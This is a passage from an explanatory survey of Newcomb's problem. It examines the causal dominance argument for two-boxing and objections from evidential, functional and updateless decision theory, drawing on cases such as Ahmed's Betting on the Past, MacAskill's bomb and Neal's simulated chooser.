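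If Wells is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who defends EDT on the grounds that evidentialists end up richer. But *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* denies that he has described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. It argues that his example can be read as four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each of them.

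### Did the two-boxer have an opportunity?

The rejoinder most relevant to Casey concerns what counts as an opportunity. Two-boxers say that Casey never had a chance at the million, because it was never in his box. A one-boxer can reply that he did have a chance, because he could have taken one box, and people who do that get the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, turns this reply into an argument using a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will.

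A neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones is about to vote in the 2008 US presidential election, and Black wants him to vote for Obama. A certain brain pattern has to occur a few seconds before Jones can decide to vote for McCain, though it doesn't guarantee that he will. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, so Black does nothing, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones nevertheless had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

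Ahmed changes this example in steps. First, Black tampers with the voting machine instead of Jones's brain, so that both buttons record a vote for Obama after the pattern occurs. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. Next, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. The O button pays $1,000 and the M button pays nothing. But if the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones, who knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000.

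This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. The pattern comes before the choice, and pressing O pays $1,000 more whether or not the pattern has occurred. EDT recommends M as long as Jones thinks the pattern precedes fewer than 99.9% of presses of O. By the reasoning about the voting machine, Jones had an opportunity to press M, since nobody would have stopped him. But he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. So he had an opportunity to get the million, and cannot blame his poverty on the lack of one.

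Ahmed's conclusion holds only if Black's readiness to intervene removes opportunities in the original example, and a two-boxer can deny that. She can also object that Jones had no opportunity to press M, because the pattern he needed never occurred. But then it is unclear in what sense he had a choice, and the dominance argument is meant for people who have one. The appeal to unequal opportunities is therefore less secure than the example of Blue and Green suggests, because eye colour doesn't limit which boxes Blue and Green can take.

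### A causally dominated option that seems right

Some of the most effective criticism of the dominance argument comes from two-boxers. Spencer and Wells's main counterexample to P1 is a case they call the Semi-Frustrater.

There are two buttons, white and black, each connected to a box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and you get the contents of the box whose button you press. You may press with either hand, and you get an extra $5 for using your right. A predictor has tried to frustrate you by putting the $100 in the box it expected you not to choose. It scanned only half of your brain, so it correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones.

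| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box | Evidential expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White, right hand** | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| **White, left hand** | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| **Black, right hand** | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| **Black, left hand** | $0 | $100 | $50 |

If you use your right hand, you have a one-in-ten chance of $105 and otherwise get $5, which averages $15. If you use your left, you have an even chance of $100, which averages $50. But your choice has no influence on where the money is, and wherever it is, pressing white or black with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same color with your left. Each left-handed press is therefore causally dominated, so P1 rules out both, but Spencer and Wells think you should obviously use your left hand.

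This example seems to support one-boxing, since the comparison of $15 with $50 looks just like the comparison of $101,000 with $900,000. Spencer and Wells see two differences. The first is that everyone who faces the buttons is in a room containing exactly $105, whereas one-boxers usually choose in rooms with more than $1,000,000 and two-boxers in rooms with $1,000. Left-handers are richer than right-handers even though the same amount is available to both, so in this case the difference in wealth does reflect a difference in rationality.

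Second, a person who tries to maximise causal expected utility in Newcomb's problem can know that she will take both boxes and still think that is the best choice. She cannot do this with the buttons. If she expects to press white with her right hand, she should be 90% confident that the $100 is in the black box, which makes black look much better. But if she then settles on black, the money is probably in the white box.

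A defender of P1 can reply that the instability concerns which button to press, not which hand to use. However often the agent changes her mind about the buttons, she knows that using her right hand would add $5 to whatever she gets from the one she presses. Two-boxers reason the same way about the $1,000, and Spencer and Wells have to explain why this reasoning should guide her in one case and not the other.

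A different defence of CDT appeals to unspecific evidence, which is too thin or ambiguous to justify an exact probability. It responds to a related example from Spencer and Wells, the Frustrater, in which you take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If the predictor expects you to take one of the boxes, it puts all $100 in the other, and if it expects you to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. The envelope seems the sensible choice, but CDT never recommends it, because the causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more.

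The reply is that you have no good basis for any exact probability about where the $100 is, even if you know exactly how probable each arrangement is given each choice. You could try to work the probability out from how likely you are to pick each box, but acting on that estimate would undermine it. Without such a probability, the causal expected utility of each box is undefined, so CDT would give no verdict here and would not mistakenly rule out the envelope.

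This reply may protect the rule of maximising causal expected utility, but it doesn't defend P1 against the button case. Causal dominance uses no probabilities, so the right-handed presses dominate however unspecific the evidence is. The reply also makes two-boxers more dependent on dominance. If the evidence about the closed box is unspecific too, the causal expected utilities of one-boxing and two-boxing are undefined, and two-boxers need a dominance principle to get any recommendation.

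### Guidance by actual value

Spencer and Wells replace P1 with a principle about when the facts can guide a choice. They first distinguish what you objectively ought to do, which is to maximise actual value, from what you rationally ought to do. Suppose there are three closed boxes. You know that the middle one holds $9 and that one of the others holds $10 and the other is empty, but you don't know which is which. Objectively you ought to take the box with $10, but rationally you ought to take the middle one, because you cannot use a fact that you have no way of knowing.

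When you can use it, they argue, you should. They require that you be in a position to know of some option that it has the highest actual value, and that you would still be in that position on the supposition that you choose it. They call this stable access. The second condition excludes cases where a predictor moves the best prize away from wherever you are going to choose, so that you may know where the $10 is only as long as you don't go for it. Their argument for two-boxing is then:

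- If you are stably in a position to know that an option uniquely maximises actual value, you are rationally required to choose it.
- In Newcomb's problem, you are stably in a position to know this about two-boxing.
- Therefore you are rationally required to take both boxes.

The buttons are not a counterexample to the first premise. You know that each right-handed press is worth $5 more than the left-handed press of the same button, but there is no option that you stably know to be best. Spencer and Wells would also answer the defender of P1 this way, since knowing that one option is better than another is not enough for guidance if you don't know which option is best.

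One-boxers can resist by denying that the objective "ought" is about actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that it might concern what you would expect from each option if you knew every fact about which your choice gives no evidence. Your choice does give evidence about the contents of the closed box, so one-boxing comes out best. Spencer and Wells object that this gives strange results in other cases. If the $100 in the Frustrater is in box A, it seems clear that, objectively, you ought to take box A, but by Ahmed's standard you should still take the $40 envelope. Their objection has some force, but a one-boxer who already rejects the ordinary use of "would have yielded more" in Newcomb's problem may not share their sense of what is clear.

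A two-boxer who doesn't want a theory of guidance could weaken P1. The weaker principle would require you to choose an option only when it causally dominates all the others, whereas P1 forbids every causally dominated option. The weaker principle doesn't apply to the buttons, because no option there dominates all the rest. Pressing white with your right hand is better than pressing white with your left, but not better than pressing black if the $100 is in the black box. Newcomb's problem has only two options, so the weaker principle still requires two-boxing, which dominates the only alternative.

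Spencer and Wells accept this principle for ideal agents, who know their own beliefs and desires and overlook no logical consequence. Such an agent can always see that the dominant option has the highest actual value, and choosing it doesn't change the payoffs from which she worked this out. They think the principle can fail for ordinary people. A firefighter, for example, has calculated the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which of them scored 10, and people will die if she stops to work it out again. She should take the middle door, even if the right-hand door dominates the others. Newcomb's problem is simple enough for ordinary people to work out, since its payoff table has only four entries. Spencer and Wells's counterexamples therefore don't affect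 the weaker principle there, but a one-boxer will still reject it, because she regards Newcomb's problem itself as a case in which the dominant option is the wrong choice.

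## Why evidential, functional and updateless theorists reject the argument

Evidential decision theorists accept P2 but reject P1, the premise that forbids causally dominated options. Two-boxing has the better outcome in both states, but this guarantees a higher expected utility only if each state has the same probability whichever option you choose. Evidentialists use probabilities conditional on your choice. When your choice is evidence about the state, these probabilities differ between the options, so two-boxing can have the lower expected utility.

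A two-boxer will say that this just restates EDT. To persuade her, evidentialists need an argument against P1 that doesn't assume EDT.

### Horgan's case for backtracking conditionals

The two-boxer keeps the contents of the box fixed when she imagines choosing differently. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981), the philosopher Terence Horgan argued that in this problem she should instead use backtracking conditionals, which let the past vary with her choice. As the blogger thiagovscoelho explains in *against newcomb* (2025), Horgan started from David Lewis's view that "if" statements about what would have happened are vague. We usually hold the past fixed and say that if a match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit. But in some contexts we reason backwards and say that if the match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it.

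The second statement describes the kind of situation in which the match would be unlit. It doesn't mean that the match being unlit causes someone not to have struck it earlier. Similarly, "if I took only the closed box, the million would be there" describes the kind of situation in which you one-box. The predictor put the money there earlier, and your choice doesn't move it.

Horgan's reason for using these conditionals is clearest when the predictor is certain to be right. You then know that your act will match the prediction, even without evidence about which act you will choose. Horgan later called this act-independent knowledge. It rules out two of the four payoffs, $0 and $1,001,000, and leaves a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. With a fallible predictor, the mismatched payoffs are very improbable rather than impossible.

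Horgan also stated the dispute in terms of power. The two-boxer says that whatever the box contains, you have the power to leave with $1,000 more by taking both. The one-boxer says that you can take either option but have no power to falsify the prediction, so you can take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000. Horgan could show only that a chooser may reasonably disregard the mismatched payoffs, not that she must. His argument therefore falls well short of refuting P1, and he concluded that the problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine norms of rationality conflict.

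thiagovscoelho objects that nobody can have the knowledge Horgan describes, because you could only know that your act will match the prediction by knowing both. This seems too strict. You can know that two good clocks agree without knowing what time either of them shows. The post replies that a mechanism reliable enough to give you such knowledge would leave you nothing to deliberate about, but a person can deliberate about something and still be predictable.

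Two-boxers such as Gibbard and Harper insist on conditionals that don't backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that either "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" or the matching statement about two-boxing must then be false, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. That is doubtful as an account of English, but a two-boxer can concede this and say that she needs conditionals for choosing, whatever people ordinarily mean by them. John Martin Fischer held that she could even grant the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998) argued in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this combination fails.

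### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010) presents a more troubling case for two-boxers. Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and also that she acts freely. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
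| **Bet 1** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | $1 | −$10 |

Ahmed puts P beyond Suzie's influence by making it about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so it causally dominates. If *p* is Suzie's probability for P, the causal expected utilities are 11*p* − 1 for Bet 1 and 11*p* − 10 for Bet 2, a difference of $9 whatever *p* is.

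But Suzie also knows that if she takes Bet 1, the past determined her to do so, in which case P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT recommends Bet 2, and it is hard to disagree.

The case also threatens the weaker version of P1 that survived Spencer and Wells's button example. That version requires you to choose an option only when it causally dominates all the others. Suzie has just two options, so the weaker principle still tells her to take the bet that she is certain to lose.

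According to Ahmed, CDT goes wrong here because of how it treats the possibility of Suzie choosing differently. Suppose P is true, so that she is going to take Bet 2. On Lewis's account, the nearest situation in which she takes Bet 1 has the same past until just before her choice, when a small miracle occurs, perhaps a neuron firing in violation of the laws of nature. She then wins $10, so Bet 1 is in effect a bet at ten to one that something will break those laws. CDT gives weight to this outcome although Suzie is certain that it won't happen.

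A two-boxer may reply that this case is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where she already accepts that two-boxers end up with less. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people two-box even then, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. That included causalists, who insisted that CDT must somehow agree. The case also requires only someone who believes in determinism, not a far-fetched predictor.

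Some causalists deny that Suzie has a decision to make. Howard Sobel argued that she can't consistently regard both bets as open to her. Sandgren and Williamson, who are causalists themselves, object in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) that this proves too much, since under determinism it would apply to every choice anyone makes.

They propose a modified theory instead. For each option, the chooser excludes any outcome she knows would require a breach of the laws. She rescales her probabilities over the remaining states to sum to one, then calculates causal expected utility as usual. The only remaining outcome of Bet 1 is a $1 loss, and the only remaining outcome of Bet 2 is a $1 gain, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary predictor can be wrong without a breach of the laws, so she keeps all four outcomes and takes both boxes.

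This is a good answer for anyone who wants to take both boxes and Bet 2, but it means that P1 is false as Spencer and Wells state it, because Bet 1 still causally dominates Bet 2. A causalist could restrict P1 to cases in which the actual laws allow every combination of option and state. But if you are certain that the laws prevent the predictor from ever being wrong, the restricted premise doesn't apply, and the modified theory appears to recommend one-boxing.

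Ahmed also gives a version in which the laws involve chance. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past that is 20% likely if Suzie takes the first bet and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first bet is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but on average people who take it lose 20 cents, while people who take the second gain 20 cents. Every outcome is now consistent with the laws, so none can be set aside as unlawful, and Sandgren and Williamson leave cases with thoroughly chancy laws for later work. A two-boxer could accept the first bet here, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would not face the near-universal agreement that made Ahmed's original case so awkward for her.

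A causal theory can also recommend Bet 2 if it lets the past vary with the choice while holding the laws fixed. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) object to this approach by describing a scientist who believes in determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. She must endorse or deny this claim in print, and she cares only about being right. If the past would have been different had she chosen differently, she can reason that denying the claim would have done no worse. A theory that permits her to deny something she is almost sure of is not much better than one that recommends Bet 1.

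### Functional decision theory and the calculator

These proposals disagree about what to hold fixed, and Wolfgang Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains why the question is hard. A causalist wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed, because both are outside your causal control. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what you will do, so holding both fixed leaves no other act to consider.

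Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed procedure that takes your beliefs and goals and returns an act. When choosing, you compare the results of different outputs of that procedure, not just of different acts. A good predictor has a model of the procedure, so your act and the prediction agree for the same reason that two working calculators agree that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. Neither calculator sends the other a signal, but both compute the same sum.

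In the dominance argument, the two-boxer imagines your act changing while the prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares object that she is imagining your body doing something different while your decision procedure, which the predictor modelled correctly, still gives its old output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows a different answer to a sum while arithmetic stays the same.

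They conclude that dominance can't be used to choose between the theories, because each theory has its own version of it. Two-boxing dominates if you hold fixed everything your act doesn't cause, but switching to two boxes makes you worse off if you hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches your act. They add an evidential version, on which one option dominates another whenever it has the higher evidential expected utility. This last version stretches the term, since dominance was appealing because it compared outcomes state by state without probabilities. But their main point doesn't depend on it. Someone who says that two-boxing is better "either way" has already assumed an answer to what should be held fixed, which is what the theories disagree about.

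A chooser facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time calculates the expected value of each choice by supposing that her decision procedure outputs it. If the procedure outputs "one box", she takes one box, and the predictor's model of the procedure almost certainly gave the same answer, so the closed box is 99% likely to be full and the expected value is $990,000. If the procedure outputs "both boxes", the closed box is only 1% likely to be full and the expected value is $11,000, so she takes one box.

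None of this involves backward causation. The procedure's output explains both the act and the prediction, and the prediction came first only because the predictor worked out that output before the agent did. *Can you control the past?*, an essay on a similar case with two identical programs, endorses the idea that you can "control" past events without causing them. Soares, a functional theorist, doubts in *notes on can you control the past* that he can personally control the past. He prefers to say that his decision procedure controls what comes after each place where it runs.

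FDT also separates two cases that EDT treats alike. Suppose that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT in its simple form advises a smoker to quit, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. FDT lets her smoke, because the lesion doesn't model her decision and would be there whatever her decision procedure returned. By the same reasoning, Nozick's man with two possible fathers should go to graduate school. Nozick had asked one-boxers for a relevant difference between such cases and Newcomb's problem, and FDT's distinction is a serious candidate. In support of it, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that before the prediction, a causalist would gladly bind herself to take one box but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

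Functional decision theory (FDT) has a large gap, which its proponents acknowledge. If your decision procedure in fact returns "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 makes 7,336. To evaluate two-boxing, you must then ask what would be true if a logical truth were false, and there is no satisfactory general account of how to do that. Applying FDT also requires knowing what depends on the procedure's output, and nobody has shown how to derive this from evidence. In Newcomb's problem these dependencies are easy to identify, but mostly because we are told that the predictor is good.

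### Updateless decision theory and two transparent boxes

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent keeps its initial probabilities when it observes something. It treats the observation as an input and chooses the response that would work out best by those probabilities. In a 2010 follow-up, Dai had the agent choose a whole policy at once, meaning a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies.

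From this point of view, the dominance argument starts too late, because it begins with the million already in the box or already absent. An updateless agent compares policies from a standpoint before the prediction, where the contents still depend on which policy the predictor will foresee. The state of the closed box is therefore like the condition of the filmgoer's windscreen, and comparing options within a column is the same mistake. Causalists reply, as they do about dispositions, that a policy worth adopting in advance may not be worth following once the boxes are in front of you.

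The disagreement is clearest when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full. Under CDT and EDT, you should take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and your choice gives you no further evidence about what the boxes contain. Under FDT and UDT, you should leave the $1,000.

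Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that you would take both boxes if you saw that the million was missing. If your policy is to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full, you have a 99% chance of finding the million, and your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. If your policy is to take both boxes even when they are full, your chance of finding the million falls to 1%, and your expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

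Yudkowsky and Soares try to make this seem less strange with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you are going to pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. When you get there, paying gains you nothing, but many people still think you should pay. The structure is the same as with the transparent boxes. But the comparison could also count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because you owe the driver something for saving your life, while nobody owes the predictor anything.

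The philosophers Schwarz and William MacAskill think such verdicts discredit the theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill describes a forced choice between two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. According to FDT, you should take the left-hand box, because a policy of doing so saves $100 almost every time and kills you only in the rare case where the predictor is wrong. MacAskill objects that you can see you are in that case.

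Defenders of FDT accept the result, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in a similar example. A blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 and threatening to do $1,000,000 of damage if you refuse, but she sends it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so under FDT you should refuse even after the letter arrives. Defenders judge a policy by how it does across all the situations in which it might operate, including the many in which no letter arrives. MacAskill judges the act by what it will do for the person who has to perform it. His standard seems more natural once someone is looking at a bomb, but travellers who follow it are left in Parfit's desert because the driver predicts that they won't pay once rescued.

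Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), disputes the claim that FDT's followers do better. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have them. He is then miserable, while a causalist in his position is childless and content. A defender can reply that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born because their fathers decided against having children. The reply is consistent, but FDT's success then depends on whom we include in the comparison, much as it did in the dispute over why two-boxers aren't rich.

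MacAskill also asks when a process counts as a prediction of your decision rather than a statistical sign of it. If a lesion both disposes people to one-box and somehow fills the opaque box, FDT treats it like the smoker's lesion and recommends two-boxing. If an agent instead checks for the lesion and fills the box only when it is present, a functional theorist may want to recommend one-boxing, although little has changed. She could answer that the agent's presence is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether the prediction would change if the output of your decision procedure changed. In that case, FDT also recommends two-boxing when the predictor relies only on such signs.

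### What kind of predictor is possible?

The method of prediction matters for P2 as well. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem comes from leaving this method unspecified. Neal defends CDT throughout but doesn't always recommend two-boxing.

An imperfect predictor needs no special powers. In Neal's scenarios, staff examine you and perhaps look up facts such as your age, your grades and where you were born. They make a statistical prediction, fill the boxes, and only then give you a room, a pencil and plenty of time to think. The prediction only has to be accurate enough for EDT to favour one-boxing, which is a low threshold. You must also have no private knowledge that would change how accurate you expect the prediction to be for you.

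P2 is plainly true here, because nothing you work out with your pencil can alter a forecast based on your school grades. Neal thinks common sense favours taking both boxes. An evidentialist can still reject P1 and take one box. But she can no longer draw support from the idea of a nearly infallible being, and it becomes harder to feel that giving up $1,000 is what gets people the million.

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail, because people can change their minds while they deliberate. Such a simulation is beyond present technology and may never be possible. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated chooser would also be conscious, and its experience would be just like yours. You therefore couldn't tell whether you were the person in the room or the simulation that the predictor runs beforehand.

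If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. The contents then causally depend on what you do, so P2 fails, and CDT itself recommends one-boxing. Even a small chance that you are the simulation is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing, provided you want the real participant to be rich whichever of the two you are. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and gives up $1,000 if you aren't, so it has the higher causal expected utility whenever the probability that you are the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that you may do best by choosing at random.

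A two-boxer may deny that a simulation would be conscious, or doubt that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation. She may also object, as Neal anticipates, that a problem in which you might be the predictor's simulation isn't the one Nozick described. But if she accepts Neal's account of the predictor, she can't defend P2 by saying that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, because she doesn't know whether they are.
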